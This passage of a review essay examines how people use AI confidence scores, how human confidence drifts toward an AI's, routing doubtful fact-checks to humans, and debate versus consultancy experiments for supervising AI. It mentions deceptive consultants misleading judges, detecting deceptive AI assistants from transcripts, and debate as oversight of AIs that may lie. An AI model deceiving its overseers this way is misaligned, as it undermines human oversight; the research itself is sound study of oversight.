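In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues gave 57 people the feedback session and 60 people only a few demonstration cases. Both groups then made 20 predictions in which they were shown the AI's advice and confidence. The feedback group was better calibrated and more accurate, both before and after seeing the advice. The group's first answers were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. Its final answers were also more accurate than the AI's, but not significantly more accurate than its first answers.

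Feedback reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. Even that reduction may have little to do with how people used the advice, because people who start with fewer wrong answers will also finish with fewer, even if they ignore the AI. On a stricter measure, limited to cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, the two groups didn't differ significantly in final accuracy or in how often they switched to the AI's answer. The feedback session therefore led to better decisions, but the evidence that it improved how people used the advice is weak.

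After feedback, people clearly went more often with whichever side was more confident, as in the example of Ana and Dan. This reduced their errors when the AI's confidence was a good guide and increased them when it was misleading. Even a well-calibrated AI's confidence is misleading fairly often in this sense. It was a good guide in 13 of the 20 cases, where the AI was either confident and right (nine) or unsure and wrong (four). In the other seven, the AI was unsure but right (six) or confident but wrong (one). Ma and colleagues think these misleading cases are one reason why over-reliance didn't fall. They advise designers to check the AI's calibration before trying to improve people's. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Cabitza, also found that the quality of the AI's confidence scores matters. When 184 people solved logic puzzles, well-calibrated scores improved their accuracy by 20%.

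Cau and Spano reused the feedback method in a second experiment with 159 people and found it less effective. Everyone made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 more, either alone or with an AI. Those who worked alone for the second 20 became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Those who answered first and then saw the AI's advice improved on both, but mainly because they moved toward the AI's answers and confidence. There was little sign that they judged the advice critically.

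This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. Ma and colleagues compared people who had received feedback with people who hadn't, while Cau and Spano compared the same people during and after feedback. If most of the benefit comes within the first few predictions, Cau and Spano would have missed it. But they are right that when people are better calibrated with an AI present, the improvement may come from the AI.

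### Drifting toward the AI's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether such borrowing continues after people stop working with the AI. They had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. In some groups the AI gave advice, in others the final answer was automatically that of the person or the AI, whichever was more confident, and in others the AI decided while the person watched. Half the people learned after every prediction whether they had been right.

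In all groups, people stated their confidence in their own answer before they saw the AI's. For each set of 40 predictions, the researchers measured how far each person's average confidence was from 80.4%. The table shows how much this distance changed from the first set, in standard deviations.

| | While working with the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.42 | −0.30 |
| No feedback on answers | −0.53 | −0.41 |
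| Feedback after every answer | −0.32 | −0.18 (could be chance) |

People's confidence moved modestly toward the AI's, and without feedback the shift mostly persisted. In the groups that received advice, people's average confidence in their first answers while working with the AI was 7.9 points from the AI's, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If the spread was similar throughout, the shift of 0.42 standard deviations is a little over two percentage points. Confidence in the final answers, given after the advice, was 3.0 points from the AI's. The AI's role made no clear difference to the shift, which occurred even in people who only watched the AI decide.

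Feedback probably weakened the drift because it showed people their own accuracy, which averaged only 64% without the AI's help. Moving toward 80% worsened calibration for the 201 of the 270 people who were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, and improved it for the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the AI.

The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, so some of the drift may have other causes. Most people started below 80%, so if practice made them more confident, the distance would shrink even without the AI. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started above 80% came down, but people with an unusually high first average tend to be less extreme the next time anyway. Better evidence of the AI's influence is that the distance grew again slightly once the AI was gone, which steadily growing confidence wouldn't explain. However,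 the three sets used different questions, and the researchers didn't match their difficulty.

It is also possible that any AI advice makes people more confident, with or without a number. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, randomly gave some of 300 people a chatbot's advice on planning events. Those who received it became more confident in their own planning, although the advice included no confidence figure. The researchers had removed an important step from each piece of advice, and people who relied on it tended not to notice that the step was missing. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were about a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when an AI displayed high certainty than when it displayed low certainty. Some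 of that difference may be because the AI was certain about easier cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give everyone the same advice but show some people a confidence figure of 60% and others 90%.

### What drift does to weighted ratings

A platform that combines several raters' verdicts can give more weight to the confident ones. If raters make independent mistakes and their confidence c is accurate, the best weight for each vote is log(c / (1 − c)). Suppose one rater chooses B with 90% confidence and two choose A with 60% each. B gets a weight of 2.20 and A gets a total of 0.81, so the platform chooses B, which is right in 80% of such cases.

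Now suppose all three have spent the morning with an AI that displays 80%, and their confidence has moved halfway toward it. The first rater says 85% and the others say 70%. B's weight falls to 1.73 and A's rises to 1.69, which is nearly a tie, although nobody has become better or worse at the task. If the raters moved all the way to 80%, A would win. The drift that Li and colleagues measured was much smaller, but it also reduces the differences in confidence that make weighting worthwhile.

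If everyone's confidence drifted by the same proportion, a platform could undo the drift with the kind of correction that fixes Ana's overconfidence, though it would have to fit the correction to answers from people who had recently worked with the AI. Uneven drift is a bigger problem because it can make good raters harder to identify. Before people worked with the AI, the more accurate ones were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 while they worked with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, both indistinguishable from zero. However, the starting correlation was so weak that chance could explain the decline.

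In the groups where the more confident side automatically won, the worse a person's calibration, the less accurate the joint decisions were, with a correlation of −0.43. Differences in skill may again explain some of this.

Asking for confidence before showing the advice doesn't fully prevent drift. Participants in this experiment gave their own number first on every question, but they had already seen the AI's numbers on earlier questions.

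### The number, the first answer and the feedback

When people do better in these experiments, the confidence question may deserve none of the credit. They also commit to an answer of their own before seeing the AI's, and some of them get feedback. Separating the three takes three comparisons:

| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Seeing advice at once, or answering first | Committing to an answer |
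| Answering first, with or without a confidence question | Stating a number |
| Stating confidence over the same number of predictions, with or without feedback | Feedback |

The second comparison matters most for a rating form, but there is little good evidence on it. The closest study is *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), in which 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. One group of 18 had to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's. By the researchers' measure, these people became more engaged, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve (p = 0.674). Compared with people who read text explanations, they also trusted the system less and found it harder to use and less useful.

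This is weak evidence against large benefits from asking. A gain of a few points could easily go undetected in a group of 18, and the other groups got explanations or other help, whereas a proper control group would have had no extra step. People were also asked the question after they had seen the AI's suggestion, and it was combined with a guess about the AI.

Evidence about committing to a first answer is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*'s (2026) review of earlier work, withholding the AI's advice or making people commit first reduces automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations do. But three interventions of this general kind failed with 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Cau and Spano cite studies in which people who answered first became more accurate only because they followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In the diabetes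 experiment, people still switched to a wrong answer in 94 of the 203 cases where they had first answered correctly alone and the AI then suggested a wrong answer.

The cleanest comparison for feedback comes from Li and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to receive it and had everyone make the same number of predictions. They found that feedback limits drift. Ma and colleagues found gains in accuracy after feedback that are larger in practical terms, but the feedback came with extra practice, so the two effects can't be separated.

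The evidence on when to ask raters about their doubt is better than the evidence on whether to ask. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when no money was at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with advice still declined only 7% of the time. Declining to answer isn't the same as giving a low number, but both depend on people noticing and admitting that they don't know. A rater who would have written "50%" before seeing the AI's verdict may no longer have any doubt to report after seeing it.

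## Human fact-checkers and the confidence of an AI rater

A platform can also use the AI's confidence, instead of the human rater's, to decide who judges. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written for real users. An AI rater and people recruited online each judged whether the sentences were accurate. The study treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer.

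The study can show whether the AI's confidence is informative and whether using it improves the verdicts. But every rater's form had the same confidence question, so the study can't show whether asking people for their confidence changes their verdicts.

### Fifty fact-checks of one sentence

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks by people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes as evidence, explained what they implied and rated the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence. A program then discarded runs with formatting errors, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The AI's verdict was the majority verdict of the remaining runs, and its confidence was the share of those runs that agreed with that verdict.

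If 33 runs remain and 20 of them rate the sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" and the confidence is 20/33, or 0.61. With only two possible ratings, the confidence can't fall below 0.5. Developers use similar vote shares as soft labels, but here all the votes come from the same model, so a mistake the model makes on every run gets a confidence of 1. The confidence was still fairly well calibrated on these sentences.

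### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In the first wave, 475 people rated the sentences without AI help, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority otherwise, which raised accuracy to 89.3%.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | Human majority right |
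|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The middle row follows from the other two. An appendix to the study gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7%, which would raise the 82% in that row to about 87%, still below the AI. On the 280 sentences, people get 280 × (0.713 − 0.605), or about 30, more right than the AI. That is 1.6% of the 1,918 sentences, and adding it to the AI's 87.7% gives the total of 89.3%.

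The method could not catch about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, because the AI's confidence on those sentences was above 0.62 and no person judged them. By the same arithmetic, even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same data they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates the gain a little. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again with ratings from a later wave. Both waves used the same sentences, so this doesn't show that the threshold would work on other text.

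### Evidence with and without a verdict

The researchers next gave separate groups of about 72 raters different parts of the AI's fact-check. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences. Figures marked "about" are rough estimates from the study's regression coefficients.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
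| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 43% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | about 46% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right. They did much worse when it was wrong because they relied on it too much, and the two effects nearly canceled out. Search results and evidence were the only help that clearly improved accuracy overall. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

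This may be partly because the quotes were often sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, so raters who weren't shown that conclusion could draw a better one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates their measure of over-reliance, which depends on whether the AI's final verdict was wrong rather than whether the material raters saw was misleading.

The researchers ran the evidence condition again with 264 people to get enough ratings for majority votes. Single raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and majority votes were right on 84.5%. By the same calculation as before, using majority votes should raise overall accuracy by 280 × (0.845 − 0.605) / 1,918, or 3.5 points, to 91.2%. The reported figure is 91.3%, and the difference is due to rounding.

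### How much of the harm came from the confidence score

Jain and colleagues' summary of the study lists the AI's explanation, confidence and labels as causes of over-reliance. Results from the separate conditions suggest that the verdict and the reasoning contributed more than the confidence score. Among raters who saw the verdict and the reasoning, adding the score made little difference. When the AI was right, accuracy was 84% with the score and 86% without it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 46% with the score and 43% without it.

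The evidence against showing the score is stronger where raters saw no reasoning. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with the score significantly harmed raters' judgments (p = 0.042). The harm from the verdict alone wasn't statistically significant, but the estimate was at least half as large and possibly almost as large, and the researchers don't report a direct test of the difference. The score may slightly increase over-reliance on the AI, but this experiment can't establish that.

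The confidence score also didn't protect raters from the AI's mistakes. Under the instructions, raters could read the score as the chance that the AI's rating was right, and it never exceeded about 62% on these 280 sentences. A rater who took the score seriously would have treated the AI's rating as little better than a coin toss. Yet among raters who saw the full output, accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong fell by about 16 points.

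### Practiced raters needed less help

In a later wave, raters from the same pool were more experienced. Single raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Sending doubtful sentences to people still raised overall accuracy, but AI help now added little.

| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Total right |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| People in the first wave, no help | 89.3% |
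| People with evidence, before the last wave | 91.3% |
| People in the last wave, no help | 90.3% |
| People in the last wave, evidence | 90.5% |
| People in the last wave, full output without confidence | 89.3% |
| People in the last wave, full output with confidence | 88.9% |

In the last wave, evidence added 0.2 points, or about four sentences. On the doubtful sentences, single raters did worse with the full output and its confidence score (70.0%) than with no help (74.1%). The full output without the score did no significant harm. This is another hint that the score matters, but again there was no direct test.

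The last wave also suggests that some of the 91.3% may be due to practice rather than evidence. The researchers had opened that experiment to everyone who had taken part before, and they note this possibility. Practiced raters without any help reached 90.3%, with fewer votes per sentence, so practice could account for about half of the two-point gain over the first wave.

Motivation seems to have a similar effect. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among raters without AI help, this bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. With the bonus, evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

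### What the form did with human doubt

Raters who couldn't decide could skip the sentence or answer "Can't confidently assess". The researchers asked them to avoid both options and scored "Can't confidently assess" as wrong. The AI could answer only "accurate" or "inaccurate".

This scoring counts an admission of doubt the same as a confident mistake. Suppose that out of 100 ratings, 70 are right, 24 are wrong and 6 are opt-outs. The recorded accuracy is 70%, although raters were right on 74.5% of the sentences they judged. If raters had guessed on those six, they would probably have got about half right, raising the recorded accuracy to about 73%. Jain and colleagues don't report how often raters opted out, so the size of this effect on the human scores is unknown.

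Opt-outs could have been useful because when a rater opts out on one of the 280 doubtful sentences, the platform can use the AI's verdict, which is right about 60% of the time on those sentences, or ask someone else. But an opt-out is a crude measure of confidence, because each rater decides how much doubt justifies one, and a request to avoid opting out will discourage some raters more than others.

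Below the verdict, the form also had a finer measure of confidence, on which raters marked themselves "not at all", "somewhat", "mostly" or "completely" confident. The researchers didn't use these answers, so the study doesn't show whether raters were more confident when their verdicts were right.

Confidence ratings from the human raters could have mattered on both sides of the rule's 0.62 threshold. If the AI's confidence in a sentence is 0.60 and the raters are guessing, the rule still uses their guess. If the AI's confidence is 0.70 and a rater has found a source that settles the question, the rule still uses the AI's verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that the level of AI confidence above which a person should accept the AI's answer depends on how sure the person is. A fixed threshold is therefore best only if all human verdicts are equally reliable.

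A platform has the practical advantage of getting the AI's confidence before it pays any rater, while human confidence is available only after someone has done the work. In the DeepMind study, 85% of the sentences needed no human verdict.

### Using both kinds of confidence

Some methods combine human and machine judgments. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a statistical model that merges predictions from people and image classifiers and accounts for differences in how they express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) used a simpler regression that gives more weight to more confident judgments. It worked well on noisy images and on forecasts of neuroscience results. But the method requires that people and machines make different mistakes and that both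 be right more often when they are more confident, and the researchers chose not to pair people with a far better machine.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried harder conditions. About 420 people answered questions on facts, long texts, science and deception, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The AI model GPT-5-mini was 19 points more accurate than the human majority. On 952 test questions, the results were:

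| Rule | Right |
|---|---|
| Always use the AI | 68.9% |
| Use people when the AI's confidence is low | 69.2% |
| Use people when the AI's confidence is low and theirs is high | 69.3% |

Human confidence therefore added about one question out of 952. On the web-search questions, which most resemble DeepMind's task, both rules scored 88.3%, compared with 86.7% for the AI alone. The study was too small to detect gains of this size reliably.

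People's confidence ratings carried some information about whether they were right. The raw ratings had a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always stating 50%, but correcting for miscalibration improved the score to 0.222. Part of that improvement may only reflect that people knew which types of question were hard. Any rule could also gain only a little, because people were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions.

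When Xu and colleagues tested how well deceptive AI assistants could be spotted from transcripts, the rule that used both human and AI confidence scored exactly the same as the AI alone on all three sets of transcripts. Human confidence should be most useful where the AI's confidence is uninformative, and in this task the AI's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones no better than chance.

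*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) had more room to improve accuracy by combining human and AI raters, because the two were about equally accurate. On 3,163 test questions, the AI model Claude Sonnet was right on 67.0% and the majority of three unaided people on 64.6%. Using whichever of the two was right on each question would have given 79.1%. Combining them with a threshold on the AI's confidence gave 67.8%, and using a regression on both the human and AI confidence gave 68.0%.

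However, that comparison is a weak test of stated confidence, because it measured human confidence by the share of the three raters who agreed, not by the confidence they had reported on a five-point scale. A separate analysis used each rater's reported confidence and kept the AI's answer unless the rater's corrected confidence was higher than the AI's. Raters who had worked through subtasks prepared by an AI reported more confidence than unaided raters, so their answers replaced the AI's more often. The combined answers were 0.5 points less accurate than with unaided raters, but this difference could be due to chance, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they had assigned people to the groups at random.

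If AI help raised raters' confidence, that would fit the income experiments, where people's confidence drifted toward the AI's. It would also make human confidence a poorer guide to when a person should overrule the AI. DeepMind's unused ratings could help test this because they cover raters who judged the same doubtful sentences with no help, with evidence alone, and with the AI's full output.

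## Debate judges who report probabilities

When an AI is confidently wrong, a rule that sends people only the answers it is unsure of will miss the mistake. Debate is meant to expose such mistakes. Two AIs argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person who knows less about it than they do reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can only question it. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't simply trust it.

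In three debate experiments, every human judge gave a number for how sure they were. The experiments can show whether those numbers were informative and, in part, whether using them improved the result. They can't show whether asking for a number changed anyone's verdict, because every judge was asked for one.

The number can serve several purposes. Suppose a judge finishes a debate 80% sure of answer B, and B is right:

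| Use of the number | What the 80% does |
|---|---|
| Record of belief | Lets researchers check whether the judge is right on 80% of such verdicts |
| Payment or score for the judge | Earns −0.32 points, where 95% would have earned −0.07 |
| Reward for the debaters | Gives B's debater −0.32 points and A's debater −2.32 |
| Weight in a vote | Makes this judge's vote count for more than a vote at 60% |

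### A score that favors honesty

The points in the table come from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, standing in for the more capable AI systems the researchers expected in the future. They read a science fiction story and argued about a hard comprehension question with two possible answers. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story that were marked as genuine.

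Judges stated a probability for each answer before the first argument and again after every round, when they could also ask questions. They then chose whether to continue or stop. Their score was:

score = log₂(final probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

The best possible score is 0, and a judge who reports 50% at the start and stops gets −1. The next table shows the expected score for different reports when a judge believes there is an 80% chance that B is right. It leaves out the penalty for continuing.

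| Stated chance of B | Score if B is right | Score if A is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.74 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 |

The honest report does best. In general, a judge who believes p and states q loses this much on average by misreporting:

p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

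This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when q equals p.

The penalty for continuing doesn't depend on the stated probability, so it gives judges no reason to misreport. It is meant to make them stop once another round is unlikely to teach them much. A judge with a justified confidence of 90% expects a score of −0.47, and one with 92% expects −0.40, so a round that raises justified confidence by even two points is worth the penalty. Judges often stopped too early anyway. In a quarter of the human debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time and effort of judging another round discouraged them.

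Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, which only determined their place on a leaderboard. This is a slightly different incentive from being paid by score, because a judge who cares only about finishing first may do better by reporting 99% a few times and getting lucky than by reporting an honest 80%. Averaging over many debates makes such luck less likely. Since every judge was on the leaderboard, the experiment can't show whether the scoring rule made their reported probabilities more honest.

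### Calibration with one side and with two

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The expected calibration error of their final verdicts was 0.11 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the error was 0.16 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies.

Michael and colleagues also plotted the probabilities judges reported at every turn. Below 90% confidence, judges were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. A likely reason for the overconfidence is that a dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that exposes the lie, which gives the judge little reason for doubt. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time.

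Judges who reported more than 90% confidence were overconfident in both formats. Those who finished a human debate at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, only four points above the accuracy across all human debates.

This overconfidence lowered the judges' scores, which averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, or roughly −0.76 and −1.04 after adding back 0.05 for each round. A judge like Ben, who always states the same figure, would have scored −0.63 by saying 84% after every debate and −0.83 by saying 74% after every consultancy. Nobody could have known those percentages in advance, but the judges' numbers, taken at face value, were worse than a constant. They may still have contained useful information. A single wrong verdict at 99% lowers the total score as much as about twenty right ones at 80%, so a few such errors can hide a good deal of resolution. Like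 Ana's numbers, the judges' numbers would need to be corrected for overconfidence before they were used.

Ordinary raters may be even less well calibrated than these judges, who learned the right answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Like the tournament forecasters, the judges had feedback that most raters never get.

### The number as a reward for debaters

The debaters in this experiment could see the judge's probability after each round. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, so a debater who moved the judge from 60% to 80% gained 0.42 points even though the verdict stayed the same.

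Asking for a number could affect the verdict in a way that it couldn't on a rating form. If the honest debater sees that the judge is 80% sure of the wrong answer, they know the last argument failed and can try another. The judges' written comments revealed some of the same information, so we can't tell how much the number added.

Michael and colleagues suggest using the same kind of reward to train AI debaters. An AI judge would learn to predict the right answer, human judges' stated probabilities, or a mixture of the two, and would score the debaters as they practice against each other. If the AI judge learned from human probabilities, it could also learn human overconfidence, which would lead it to reward arguments that make people feel certain too highly. The researchers recommend calibration training and continuous feedback for the human judges.

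Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used an AI's confidence in a similar way, but without any training. Their program generated up to 32 versions of each argument and kept the one that made an AI stand-in for the judge most confident in the debater's answer. In one of their examples, two versions of an argument for the same answer led to confidences of 99.98% and 95.3%, a difference that a verdict alone would not have shown.

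Selecting arguments this way made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Rewarding an AI for raising a judge's confidence seems much safer when an opponent can respond.

### Setting aside doubtful verdicts

Khan and colleagues then had copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate in front of human judges, using questions from the same collection of stories. They chose 21 judges from 30 candidates based on how well the candidates agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

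The judges gave their verdict and confidence together, on a single scale from 5% to 95%. This is similar to the merged buttons that made students worse at judging dots, although a judge who has read a whole debate can settle on an answer before using the scale. In about 4% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge's written explanation showed that they had meant to choose the other answer. The researchers don't say whether the scale caused these errors.

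In debates where the judge only read the transcript, the researchers tried rejecting every verdict with a confidence below 75%. This kept 65% of the questions, and the verdicts on those were 94% accurate. With an overall accuracy of 88%, 100 verdicts would divide roughly like this:

| Judge's confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 65 | 61 | 4 |
| Below 75% | 35 | 27 | 8 |
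| All | 100 | 88 | 12 |

A platform that rechecked the doubtful third would find about two-thirds of the mistakes, twice as many as in a random third. This is the strongest evidence from debates that a human judge's stated confidence is useful. But the 94% applies to an easier set of questions, and the platform gains only if it can answer the other 35 a better way or do without them. If the verdicts are for training, leaving those questions out may be a bad idea, as the summarization researchers found.

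These judges were underconfident in debates, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident at the top of the scale. The 95% limit may have helped by ruling out the near-certain answers that hurt the earlier judges' results so much.

### Asking before and after

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave 507 online participants questions about little-known science and technology. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. Each person chose one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the main debate condition, they then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, answered the question again and gave a new confidence rating. In the consultancy condition, people questioned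 a single copy instead.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, while consultancy did not. The best evidence for debate is that 19 people corrected a mistake and only 4 abandoned a right answer. People in both groups answered twice, so being asked a second time can't explain the difference. But the groups started ten points apart, and the nine-point gap in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

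Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate. Platform operators who took rising confidence as a sign that raters were learning would have preferred consultancy.

Verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were more often correct. Carro and colleagues pooled the main debate condition with debates that people judged before a group discussion. Verdicts in this pool were right 61.3% of the time, rising to 74.0% when confidence was at least 75 and 75.0% when it was at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met the threshold of 85, which implies that the rest were right about 56% of the time.

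That difference is real, but a platform here would have to set aside nearly three-quarters of the verdicts to reach 75%, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges reached 94% while keeping almost two-thirds of the questions. Calibration is harder to assess because 0 on this scale meant "not at all confident", so, as on *PADMÉ*'s scale, a 50 doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance of being right.

People who were less confident before the debate improved about four percentage points more than more confident people, as one would expect if confidence reflects how much a person has left to learn. The difference was too small to rule out chance (p > 0.15 however the researchers divided the sample).

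### What the weights added

Carro and colleagues report their highest human accuracy for weighted voting, in which each person's vote counted in proportion to the confidence they stated after the debate, with no correction. They formed the 72 groups of three afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the members of a group never met.

| Rule | Groups right before | Groups right after | Gain |
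|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) | 14 groups |
| Weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) | 14 groups |

Weighting was ahead of the plain majority by two groups both before and after the debate, so the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% is an effect of the debate.

Weights of this kind can rarely overturn the majority in a group of three. One person outvotes two others only if their number is larger than the other two combined. The average confidence after the debate was 67.5, so two average voters add up to 135, which nobody can match on a scale that ends at 100. In the earlier example of one rater who is 90% sure of B and two who are 60% sure of A, logarithmic weights favored B, but adding the raw numbers favors A by 120 to 90. The test was therefore weak, but the researchers couldn't have just switched to logarithmic weights, because those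 require probabilities and their scale didn't collect any.

Khan and colleagues collected between four and eight verdicts on each question and found that weighting them by confidence beat the other ways of combining them. Weighting raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Most of that gain probably comes from having more judges. If three judges make independent mistakes and each is right 88% of the time, a plain majority is right 96% of the time. With 47 questions, each is worth about two percentage points, so the advantage of weighting may be about one question. Weighting also breaks most ties between an even number of judges, which the plain majority rule broke at random.

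Weighting by confidence made a bigger difference in panels of AI judges. Carro and colleagues built panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to start from a true or a false belief about the topic. Half of the panels had four copies with the true belief and three with the false one, and the other half had the reverse. The researchers rescaled the copies' confidence before using it as a weight.

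| Panels | Plain majority right | Weighted vote right |
|---|---|---|
| Most copies start with the true belief | 91.9% | 81.3% |
| Most copies start with the false belief | 20.7% | 42.9% |
| All | 56.3% | 62.1% |

Weighting votes by confidence let confident minorities win, which corrected the verdict in many panels where the majority was wrong but made it wrong in some where the majority was right. The overall gain depends on the researchers' choice to have the majority start with the false belief in half the panels. With these figures, weighting helps only if that happens in more than about a third of panels. If it happened in a fifth of them, the plain majority would be right 77.7% of the time and the weighted vote 73.6%.

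### When correct judges gave way

The paper also had AI judges discuss a debate in panels of three copies. Copies given the true belief changed their answer 29.3% of the time when they were in the minority, compared with 21.1% for copies given the false belief. The copies with the true belief changed their answers more often even though they were slightly more confident (81.5 against 78.7).

This is weak evidence about human panels, since no people were involved and the difference could be due to chance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.22). The difference was also reversed in panels that mixed different AI models. The copies' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy because they reported between 4 and 13 points more confidence in answers that matched the belief in their instructions, whether or not those answers were right.

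People who discussed a debate in small groups showed no such pattern. Of 127 participants, 7 gave up a right answer during the discussion and 6 gave up a wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. A platform that collects confidence after raters talk to each other would therefore get higher confidence ratings without more accurate verdicts.

### Could the first number anchor the judge?

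Every judge in these experiments had to state their confidence as a number, so the accuracies of 84%, 88% and 57.6% don't show whether the same people would have done better or worse without being asked. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable, because judges stated numbers in both. It would mislead only if the question helped more in one format than in the other, for instance by reminding judges who hear only one side that they might be wrong.

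Carro and colleagues' participants also chose a statement and entered a number for their confidence before reading the debate. Someone who has just entered 80 may defend that choice while reading the arguments, or may adjust too little from 80, which psychologists call anchoring. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 35 were still wrong after it. Anchoring could be one reason, but their existing beliefs about the topic or a persuasive case for the wrong statement could also explain it.

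In another condition, 89 people read the debate and then answered a different question about the same topic, so they had no earlier answer or number to defend. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who answered the original question again. If a first answer held people back badly, one might expect a bigger improvement with a new question. However, the margin of error on this comparison is about 14 points either way. The debate also hadn't directly addressed the new question, which would make it harder and could cancel out any benefit of a fresh start.

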